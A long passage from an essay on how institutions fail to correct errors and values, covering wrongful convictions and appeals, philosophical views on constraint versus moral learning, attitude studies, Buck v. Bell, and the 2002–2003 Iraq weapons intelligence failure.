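Appeal judges don't normally decide again whether a defendant is guilty. When a prisoner argues that the evidence was too weak, under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979) they must view it in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have convicted. If a witness has confidently identified the wrong man, a rational juror could have believed her, so the conviction stands. Sixty of the 133 innocent prisoners made this argument, and one won. Eyewitnesses had helped convict 79 per cent of the 200, but no court reversed a conviction on the ground that the police had prompted the identification.

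Another rule lets a court excuse a trial error as harmless if it did not affect the verdict. Judges are more likely to think so when the other evidence looks strong, so one piece of false evidence can lead them to excuse an error involving another. Courts relied on this rule in 32 per cent of the 133 cases, and in 10 per cent they called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". Earl Washington had falsely confessed to a murder, and a federal appeals court was impressed that he knew details of the crime without prompting. Garrett points out that an innocent man could have learned such details only from the police.

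Appeal courts have good reasons to defer to juries. Jurors see the witnesses, while appeal judges read a transcript years later, and retrying every case would take far longer and might add new mistakes. Appeals can still catch a wrong instruction to the jury or an unlawful search. But on guilt, a court that must accept the jury's view of the witnesses will make nearly the same errors as the jury.

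Of the 18 innocent people whose convictions the courts reversed, 12 faced new trials before the DNA tests, and new juries convicted all 12 again on the old evidence. DNA cleared the other six before they could be retried. As with the economists in 2007, new people deciding separately could not make up for misleading information that they all shared.

Information from outside the trial finally corrected these errors, and courts often resisted it. At least initially, they refused 16 of the 200 prisoners a DNA test, and they denied relief to at least 12 after early results had pointed to innocence. Forty-one people needed a pardon from a governor or other executive authority. State legislatures also helped by creating a right to testing outside the ordinary appeals. *DNA laws and the pursuit of racial justice* (2026) argues that these laws led states to exonerate significantly more wrongly convicted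 Black Americans, and to do so sooner. Black people made up 62 per cent of Garrett's 200.

DNA tests can reveal only mistakes about facts. Every court that heard Carrie Buck's case, up to the US Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), approved her forced sterilisation, and no laboratory test would have helped her.

### How many convictions are wrong

The best estimate of how often courts convict innocent people is for death sentences, because lawyers and courts examine those cases most closely. Samuel Gross and colleagues published it in 2014, after studying 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 (1.6 per cent) had been cleared. But about 36 per cent had had their sentences reduced, usually to life in prison, and after that few people kept looking for evidence of their innocence.

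Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many would eventually have been cleared if everyone had remained under threat of execution. They put it at at least 4.1 per cent, or about 300 people, which implies that roughly 190 innocent people had not been cleared. Most of these were probably serving life sentences. An appeal that saved an innocent prisoner from execution could thus reduce the chance that anyone would discover the wrongful conviction.

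Garrett cites two broadly similar earlier estimates: at least 2.3 per cent for death sentences between 1973 and 1989, and 3.3 to 5 per cent for rape-murder death sentences in the 1980s. Nobody knows the rate for burglary or assault, where most prisoners pleaded guilty and few still have a lawyer working on their case years later.

The National Registry of Exonerations, a database run by American universities, lists more than 3,600 people cleared between 1989 and the end of 2024, including 147 in 2024. It recorded misconduct by officials in about 70 per cent of the 2024 cases, such as police or prosecutors hiding evidence that would have helped the defendant. An appeal court that reads only the trial record is unlikely to notice evidence that officials kept out of it.

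## Attitude studies and history: whether institutions change values or only conduct

When a court frees an innocent prisoner, it constrains the prosecutor who hid the evidence, but it may not correct his values. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much institutions can correct people's values, and psychologists and economists have more recently tried to measure it.

### Governing knaves and devils

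The best-known statement of the constraint view is in David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest, and should arrange offices so that pursuing this interest also serves the public. Otherwise, he argued, citizens would depend on their rulers' good will, which he did not count as security.

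Hume didn't think most people were knaves and called the maxim "false in fact", but he defended it by arguing that people behave worse in groups. A man acting alone worries about his honour, but a party member can count on his colleagues to approve of whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the honest ones have no effect on the result. Hume's argument is a reason to expect a committee to be less scrupulous than its members, even if it is better informed.

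Hume's main example was the House of Commons, which could have taken all power from the king by refusing him money. He thought it held back because many members wanted the offices the Crown could give them. He accepted that critics might call this corruption, but he considered some of it necessary. Madison later relied on ambition in much the same way.

Immanuel Kant went further in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they were rational. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these selfish aims against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none, without having to become better people. But Kant thought constraint could also prepare people for moral improvement. Everyone believes he would respect the law if he could trust others to do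 the same, and a government that restrains the others removes his excuse. Kant called this a great step towards morality, though not yet a moral step.

The constraint view explains conduct well where somebody is watching and can impose a penalty, as with the Brazilian mayors who stole less when they could run again. It explains less well who will impose the penalty. Purely self-interested people in the place of South Korea's half-hearted soldiers would have calculated which side was going to win. A constitution therefore seems to need some people who value its rules, though perhaps not very many.

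### Institutions as moral learning

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that institutions can help people acquire better values. Like John Dewey, she describes democracy as an experiment. People in different situations point out problems, the government tries a policy, and elections and protests show whether it has worked. Shutting people out makes this learning worse. Anderson's example is community forestry groups in South Asia, which excluded women and so lost much of what women could have told them.

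Anderson sees social movements as the main means of moral learning. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), she describes a movement as a way to correct or counteract the moral biases of the powerful. She credits the British abolitionists with inventing most of the methods, including local chapters, petitions, book tours and reports on how legislators had voted. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, from the University of Bath, recounts her example of John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader who had no scruples about his work. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. This looks like a correction of his values, because no law could have forced him to feel horror.

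Movements can also spread bad values, and Anderson agrees that they are not inherently progressive. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging whether a change is progress by how it came about, which avoids assuming that today's values are right. A change is more likely to be progress if it resulted from reducing bias or from "experiments in living", in which people try a new arrangement and see how it goes.

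But deciding what counts as bias may already require a moral judgement. A slaveholder could say that pity had biased the abolitionists. Anderson's best reply is probably that we can recognise some biases before we settle the moral question. People who profit from an answer are poor judges of it, whatever the answer is, and slaveholders profited greatly from the view that slavery was acceptable.

Another difficulty is that abolition may have been a lucky accident. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the historian Christopher Brown, people in many civilisations questioned slavery and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but no lasting campaign against it succeeded before the British one. If societies reliably corrected their values, several independent movements should have arisen, so that one could succeed where another failed, but there seems to have been no such backup.

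In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell try to explain when people extend moral concern to outsiders and why this is so rare. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour of water fleas, some species of which grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. Similarly, they argue, people tend to develop exclusive moralities if they grow up among signs of disease, scarcity or attack. Public health, policing and markets reduce these dangers and give people reasons to cooperate with strangers. Concern for outsiders is therefore a "luxury good", which becomes widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. It can shrink again if conditions get worse, or if leaders convince people that they have.

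Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Players from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. But fair-minded people may find it easier to build markets in the first place. Eighteenth-century Britain was comparatively rich and secure, yet it was a leading slave-trading nation. Buchanan and Powell can accommodate this because they claim only that good conditions are necessary for progress, not sufficient.

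The philosopher Allan Gibbard, reviewing Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds the pattern plausible but asks why criticising a norm should improve it. People who examine their norms can also change them for the worse. If Buchanan and Powell are right, corrected values may last no longer than the institutions that produced them, because people could become hostile to outsiders again once they feel unsafe.

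### What counts as a moral error

To say that an institution corrected someone's values, we need a standard by which the old ones were mistaken. A moral realist holds that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, Newton was wrong to trade in slaves even when his conscience was clear, and a whole society can be wrong too. Condorcet's theorem can then apply to moral questions in principle, since there is a correct answer for voters to find. But anyone who checks the voters' answer has to use moral intuitions that may contain the same error.

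Another standard is the person's own reflective judgement, under which people err when their values differ from the ones they would hold if they were well informed and had thought carefully. One advantage of this standard is that researchers can partly measure it by asking people for their views before and after they reflect. By this standard, the younger Newton was in error because the older Newton rejected his values, but a slaveholder who could reflect for years and remain content would not be in error. The wrong but persuasive arguments that worry Wei Dai could also corrupt the reflection itself. If members of a committee would reach different values on reflection, there may be no single right answer for their majority to find.

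A proceduralist judges a decision by how the group reached it. The strictest version recognises no correct answer apart from a fair procedure, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* objects that theories with an independent standard of correctness, including Estlund's, tend to treat people who still disagree after a debate as simply mistaken, when their criticism may reveal something the majority has not understood. Laws supporting slavery fail the procedural test because enslaved people had no say in them. But if everyone takes part and the majority still chooses something cruel, a strict proceduralist cannot easily call the choice a mistake, whereas Estlund can because his theory has an independent standard.

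These standards usually agree about notorious injustices, so historians can often identify a value failure without choosing one standard over another. The standards disagree more about unfamiliar questions, where people would most like an institution to guide them.

### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

A group may lack a coherent view even if every member has one. Suppose three judges are hearing a claim that a builder broke a contract. By law, he must pay only if the contract was valid and he broke it.

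| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that the contract was valid, that the builder broke it and that he owes nothing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve it. No rule can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members equally, decide each question by the same method using only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

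The court can avoid this by voting on the two reasons and deriving the outcome, or by voting only on the outcome. Suppose each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each reason, independently of the other judgements. If the builder should pay, the court reaches the right outcome 61 per cent of the time by voting on the reasons and 49 per cent by voting on the outcome. But if the contract was valid and he did not break it, the court wrongly makes him pay 17 per cent of the time by voting on the reasons and 11 per cent by voting on the outcome. If all four combinations of valid or invalid, broken or unbroken are equally common, both methods are right about 81 per cent of the time overall, so the choice between them mostly determines who suffers from the court's errors.

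The dilemma also makes it risky to infer people's values from what their institutions do. A parliament could vote that refugees deserve protection and that the country can afford it, then reject a bill to protect them, without any member being a hypocrite. Researchers therefore have to study attitudes separately from institutional decisions.

### Court rulings, laws and private opinions

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck recruited more than 1,600 people before the ruling and gave them one of two versions of an article about the case (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). People who read that the court would probably support gay marriage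 thought that other Americans supported it more, and became more supportive themselves.

The real ruling had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times around the decision. Immediately after it, people perceived more public support for gay marriage than they had before, but their own opinions had not changed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports the same pattern among both liberals and conservatives. Someone who still disapproves of gay marriage may keep quiet at work if he believes his colleagues support it. The ruling then constrains him through his colleagues, who may not know it.

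The surveys covered only about five months, and everyone in the country heard about the ruling at once, so there was no unaffected comparison group. Perceptions of public opinion also don't always move in the direction of a court's ruling. When the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Americans' own opinions about abortion again showed no direct effect, but this time people thought public support for abortion had grown. News coverage of the opposition to the ruling may have caused this.

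In 2019, Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues studied a longer period, using about a million responses to online tests of anti-gay bias collected over twelve years. Bias was already declining, and it declined more sharply after a state legalised same-sex marriage on its own, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. But in the 15 states that waited for the Supreme Court to impose it, bias increased after the ruling. Hehman told Inverse that people there may have felt that the federal decision threatened their values, and that he suspected the backlash had since faded.

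This is some evidence that laws can change private attitudes over several years, and that outsiders who impose a law can make attitudes worse, at least for a time. It is not conclusive, because states where opinion was already changing quickly probably legalised same-sex marriage earlier, and the people who took the tests were volunteers. Democratic consent alone cannot explain the difference between the states, since courts had legalised same-sex marriage in most of the earlier states too.

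### Women leaders and a weekend in Texas

India provides stronger evidence because chance decided which villages experienced the institution. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in West Bengal officials in effect chose the councils at random. In a 2009 study, Lori Beaman and colleagues had villagers listen to a political speech read by either a man or a woman. Men rated the female speaker as less effective in villages where the leadership had never been reserved, but this bias disappeared in villages where it had been.

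However, villagers' preference for male leaders did not change. Experience had corrected the men's mistaken belief about women's ability, but not the part of their attitude that most resembled a value. Behaviour changed nonetheless. In villages where the leadership had been reserved for women for two terms in a row, women were more likely to stand for, and win, seats that were also open to men.

The effects on the next generation may have been deeper. In a later study of the same area, Beaman and colleagues found that the gap between what girls and boys aged 11 to 15 hoped to do in life was about a third smaller where a woman had led the council for two terms. This suggests that studies of adults could miss much of what an institution eventually changes, although the study measured hopes rather than moral values.

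James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, which give participants balanced briefings and moderated discussions, are a more direct attempt to change minds. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues held one near Dallas called America in One Room. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend questioning experts and discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group stayed at home and answered the same surveys.

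Democrats and Republicans generally moved closer together on the issues that had divided them most, and they came to dislike each other less. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. These changes look like correction by the reflective standard, since people revised their views after getting information and hearing objections, though people can change their minds about a policy while keeping the values that led them to favour it. A Democrat who learns that the bonds would cost more than she had assumed may care about poor children as much as before.

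A follow-up about a year later found that participants differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted in 2020. Fishkin and his colleagues explained this mainly by a lasting increase in political engagement. The weekend therefore seems to have had some lasting effect on how participants behaved as citizens, which is a much weaker finding than a permanent change in values. The participants had also agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers, which many people would not do.

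### When a fine weakens a duty

Designing institutions for knaves could also damage people's existing good motives. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled. When the centres abolished the fine about three months later, parents continued to arrive late just as often.

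The usual explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers and came to regard lateness as a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment or penalty displaces a moral motive. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered a simpler explanation, that the small fine showed parents that nothing worse would happen if they were late. In that case the parents learned a fact, and their values may not have changed. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and ten centres is a small sample.

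The economist Samuel Bowles collects many such cases in *The Moral Economy* (2016), which he presents partly as an answer to Hume. The Boston fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and cut the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. On the following Christmas and New Year's Day, about ten times as many firefighters called in sick as the year before. If treating people as knaves leads them to act like knaves, governments that follow Hume's maxim can make it more accurate.

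Penalties don't always have this effect. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, shoppers cut their use of the bags by more than 90 per cent within weeks. Bowles thinks the tax worked because people understood it as a moral message. A penalty can therefore support a duty or undermine it, depending on what people take it to mean. For instance, if a parliament charges members a small fee for declaring their financial interests late, they might treat the fee as the price of keeping those interests secret for longer.

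### *Buck v. Bell*

The worst failures occur when everyone who could impose a constraint shares the bad value. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for his project of improving human heredity (Wilson, 2017, *Eugenics and Philosophy*). By the 1920s hundreds of American colleges taught the subject, and many prominent scientists supported it. In 1924 Virginia's legislature allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates they considered "feeble-minded" and likely to pass the condition on.

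The first person they chose to sterilize was Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old whose foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. The institution's board ordered the operation. A county court and Virginia's highest court approved it, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court did too, by eight votes to one.

Five bodies, counting the legislature, had to approve Buck's sterilization, but this gave her little protection because they were far from independent. Virginia had based its law on a model written by Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist, who then gave evidence against Buck without having met her. Her lawyer was a former director of the institution that sought to sterilize her and a friend of the opposing lawyer. He called no witnesses, so the higher courts reviewed a record he had barely challenged. The historian Paul Lombardo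 has shown that Buck had done normally at school and that her daughter later made the honour roll.

Buchanan's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* uses coercive eugenics to challenge how many philosophers think about ethics. He faults eugenics for bad empirical work as well as a misunderstanding of rights. The courts were certainly wrong about Carrie Buck's abilities, but they would have seriously wronged her even if she had had a hereditary disability. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a state that could ask its best citizens to die in war could demand a lesser sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State". No discovery in genetics could refute that comparison, because it depends on how much a person's body should count against the public's convenience.

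Some institutions had resisted sterilisation laws earlier. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1905, and in the following decade courts struck down several states' laws, often because they singled out one group unfairly or gave people no proper hearing. Laughlin studied these rulings and included notice, a hearing and a right of appeal in his model law so that it would survive similar challenges. The courts' objections thus helped him write a law that later courts would accept.

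The most persistent objectors took their values from elsewhere. Catholic organisations fought sterilisation bills in several states, and Pope Pius XI condemned the practice in 1930. Pierce Butler, the court's only Catholic, cast the only dissenting vote in *Buck v. Bell* but did not explain it. Scientific support also weakened. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan criticised eugenicists' claims about heredity in the 1920s, and a committee of the American Neurological Association rejected compulsory sterilisation in the 1930s.

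The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law in 1942 because it would have sterilised repeat thieves but not embezzlers, but the Court left *Buck v. Bell* in place. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in all, many of them after the world had learned of Nazi Germany's programme. The practice declined as the civil rights and disability rights movements changed public opinion and lawyers took up victims' cases. In 1973 lawyers sued on behalf of Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, Black sisters aged 14 and 12 in Alabama, whose mother had marked an X on a consent form she could not read. The case helped bring about federal rules on consent. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, fifty years after passing it, but the Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

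## Official inquiries: the Iraq weapons failure of 2002–2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, mostly because they shared poor information and a mistaken assumption. Carrie Buck, by contrast, lost in every court largely because the judges shared a bad value. Investigators later read the secret files on Iraq and questioned the analysts, and a search of the country established the facts about its weapons, so we can trace in detail how a set of checks failed together.

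### Rival analysts

Congress created the CIA in 1947, partly so that one agency would piece together scattered warnings, which nobody had done before Pearl Harbor. But the State Department and the armed forces kept their own analysts, and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, also has its own. By 2002 more than a dozen agencies collected or analysed intelligence. Landau defended this kind of duplication.

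The agencies combine their views in a National Intelligence Estimate. A council of senior analysts circulates a draft, the agencies argue over it, and any that still disagree can add a dissent. This usually takes several months. In September 2002, as the Bush administration pressed for action against Iraq, Senator Richard Durbin asked for an estimate within three weeks. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons. They had time for only one long meeting to settle their differences.

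The agencies concluded in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's analysts saw no compelling case that the nuclear programme had restarted. The Energy Department disputed the main evidence for a restart, and Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading germs. No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

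After the invasion of March 2003, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's capability to produce weapons of mass destruction had essentially ended in 1991. Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild it once sanctions were lifted, mainly because of Iran.

Three official inquiries tried to explain the error. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 200 interviews. Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led a review of British intelligence the same year. The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush had appointed, covered Iraq in the *Case Study* chapter of its 2005 report.

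### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 American agencies obtained samples of high-strength aluminium tubes from a shipment bound for Iraq. Iraq tried to buy over 100,000 of them, according to Albright (2003). CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that a bomb needs, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. Rocket experts at the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges.

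The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were too narrow and thick-walled to make good centrifuges and were probably for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's analysts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, came to the same conclusion.

The tubes were for rockets, and the agencies that believed otherwise could have found this out. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the Army's rocket analysts said they had not received its report. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested looking up the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When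 Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove.

The Energy Department nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on reports that Iraq was shopping for magnets and other equipment, reassembling its nuclear scientists and seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. Counting each line of reasoning once produces another discursive dilemma:

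| | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is the other evidence enough by itself? | Is Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The estimate's statement that "most agencies" believed in the programme made it hard to see that the CIA and the Energy Department had incompatible reasons for believing in it. The CIA's view of the tubes won a majority because the DIA and the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite pictures sided with it, and each agency had one vote regardless of how much it knew about centrifuges.

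The Silberman-Robb Commission considered the Energy Department's position flawed because there was no evidence that Iraq had obtained the equipment or wanted the magnets for nuclear work. A department analyst denied that anyone had applied political pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

### One source who looked like many

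In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany, whom the Americans called Curveball, began to describe lorries that could make biological weapons. German intelligence would not let Americans question him, but it passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, a Pentagon spy service, which had sent out almost 100 reports of his claims by September 2001.

The estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources without explaining that nearly all the detail came from Curveball. He had supplied so many reports that they could give the impression of many witnesses. Three other people supplied one report each. One of them later recanted. The CIA and a foreign service had identified another as a fabricator months before the estimate, but Defense HUMINT had failed to withdraw his report.

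Analysts thought they had checked Curveball's story. Satellite pictures showed buildings where he said they were, and American contractors found that his design would work. A CIA operations officer objected that this proved only that he had visited the sites. The pictures also showed a wall across the route that he said the lorries took. Analysts guessed that it was a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive the satellites.

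Several people could have stopped Curveball's reports, but each left the job to someone else. Defense HUMINT described itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge his honesty. A senior CIA officer learned from a German contact that Curveball might be making things up, but did not think this mattered much because he assumed there were other sources. This is what Sagan calls social shirking, and the secrecy of intelligence work makes it worse because people cannot easily see how much their colleagues are relying on them.

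At a meeting in December 2002, the CIA operations officer who had objected argued heatedly with the agency's main analyst on the subject. The deputy director's assistant trusted the analyst and played down the doubts in his memo on the meeting. The commission found that criticism of Curveball generally became milder when people wrote it down or passed it upwards. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003 without having heard of the doubts.

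Investigators later discovered that Curveball had lost his job in 1995 and was abroad when, by his account, he witnessed an accident that killed twelve workers in 1998. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, or concentrated uranium ore. In one report, the service provided what it said was the word-for-word text of the agreement. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger, where a former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract.

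In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome what appeared to be the original documents. State Department analysts soon warned that they might be fakes. CIA officers received the documents but did not keep copies, and the CIA's weapons analysts did not get any for several months. The analysts kept answering officials' questions from the old reports. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

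When the United States finally gave the IAEA copies of the documents, the agency's experts recognised them as forgeries almost at once. They found forged signatures, spelling mistakes, wrong titles for officials and a reference to an out-of-date law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

The IAEA's experts detected the forgery because they examined the documents themselves, whereas most analysts had relied on other people's accounts of them. They also did not have to assume that Iraq was hiding a programme. Their director told the Security Council about the forgery on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. The agency was only a partial cross-check, because it could expose the error but had no power to block the war.

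Lord Butler's review still defended the British claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, on the grounds that Britain had other intelligence. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991, and reported that Iraq had apparently turned down an offer of uranium in 2001.

### How many judgments were independent

Curveball and the Niger documents show how shared sources can make a few judgments look like many. Suppose mobile laboratories are initially as likely to exist as not, and a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they do not. One report raises the chance that they exist to 75 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 96 per cent. Three reports that repeat one man's story should leave it at 75 per cent.

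Intelligence services made this mistake harder to avoid by exchanging reports without naming their sources. A second country's service might seem to confirm a claim that it had heard from the same person. Agreement among several governments could therefore be little better evidence than one informant's word.

Over the decade after the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies also came to share an assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons. They had been embarrassed to learn after the war that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they resolved not to be fooled again. Several informants said before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. In twelve years, the agencies did not produce a single paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. When a dozen agencies interpret vague evidence using the same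 assumption, their agreement comes mostly from that assumption.

Analysts also built new estimates on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. They saw satellite pictures of lorries at ammunition depots and took the cargo to be chemical shells. They concluded that Iraq had recently made more of these shells, and that its stockpile had therefore grown. If each of these three steps has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 per cent. Analysts also thought that activity at the depots had increased, without realising how much more often satellites were photographing them.

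Errors even spread from one subject to another. Analysts of chemical weapons had been starting to conclude that Iraq had few of them, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. George Tenet, the CIA's director, defended the estimate by pointing out that it was consistent with many years of earlier judgments (Tenet 2003, *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*). That consistency would be reassuring only if analysts had reached each judgment independently of the earlier ones.

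Missing a threat would probably have brought analysts more blame than raising a false alarm, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Suppose each agency considers a missed weapon nine times as bad as a false alarm. It will then warn whenever it puts the chance of a weapon above 10 per cent. Three agencies that privately put the chance at 15, 40 and 80 per cent will all give the same warning, and the reader will not know that they disagree. Analysts in 2002 did lean towards the worst case, because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they did not explain this in the estimate.

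### Pressure, groupthink or a reasonable mistake

Many critics blamed political pressure. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence of it, and the analysts it questioned all said pressure had not changed their judgments. Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that the Senate committee also found no pressure, but that three Democratic senators disagreed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the sudden shift from earlier assessments to the October estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence.

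The analysts' denials are weak evidence, because people don't always notice what has influenced them and may not want to admit it. The timing is stronger evidence, since Curveball's reports had led the agencies to raise their estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office. Open pressure therefore seems unlikely to have been the main cause, although the Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the case for war suggests that officials sometimes anticipated what their superiors wanted.

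According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*, the Senate committee blamed groupthink for leaving analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes. The psychologist Irving Janis had used the term to describe how members of small, close-knit groups suppress their doubts to preserve harmony. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that it did not fit analysts scattered across several agencies. The analysts had also argued fiercely about the tubes. They were more like Knight and Leveson's programmers, who made the same mistakes without consulting each other.

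Jervis thought the analysts had drawn a reasonable conclusion from Saddam's behaviour, and that their real failing was overconfidence. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed inspectors. Some of his generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Better methods would probably have led analysts to conclude that Iraq likely had weapons but that the evidence was thin. *Why Intelligence Fails*, a Shepherd Express review of Jervis's book, quotes his view that people's reading of the evidence was "strongly influenced by their expectations and needs".

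Jervis also gave two arguments that political pressure was not the main explanation. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war mostly believed Iraq had the weapons too. And American analysts resisted the administration's claims about links between Saddam and al-Qaeda, where pressure was probably strongest. The first argument is weaker, because the foreign services had often received the same reports as the Americans.

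Jervis's explanation of the overall judgment seems the best of the three, and the commission largely agreed that analysts could not reasonably have concluded that Saddam had disarmed. But Jervis is too generous to the analysts about the individual pieces of evidence, since anyone who compared the tubes with Iraq's declared rockets could have seen that they matched.

### Why outsiders missed it

Congress had a motive to check the president, because Democrats controlled the Senate. But members received the estimate only about ten days before they voted on the war, and the Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond its summary. The Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23, with 29 of its 50 Democrats in favour. The Heritage Foundation notes that the Senate committee's report didn't examine how well the committee had done its own job before the war.

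The public knew even less. The classified summary begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". The council had started the public paper before the classified one, and many such phrases were dropped in an attempt to make the two match.

Journalists often depended on the officials whose claims they needed to check. In September 2002 the New York Times reported that, according to officials, Iraq was seeking tubes for centrifuges. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same day. Viewers could easily have taken the newspaper and the vice president for two independent sources. The paper admitted in 2004 that some of its coverage had not been rigorous enough. Reporters at the Knight Ridder newspapers were more sceptical, partly because they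 talked to lower-ranking officials who doubted the case for war, but they had less influence in Washington.

Britain's intelligence service had its own informants, but some of them were unreliable too. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that Butler's committee criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources. Key claims based on agents' reports had to be withdrawn after the war, according to *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004). British analysts were more careful about the aluminium tubes, noting that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear programme.

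### Where values entered

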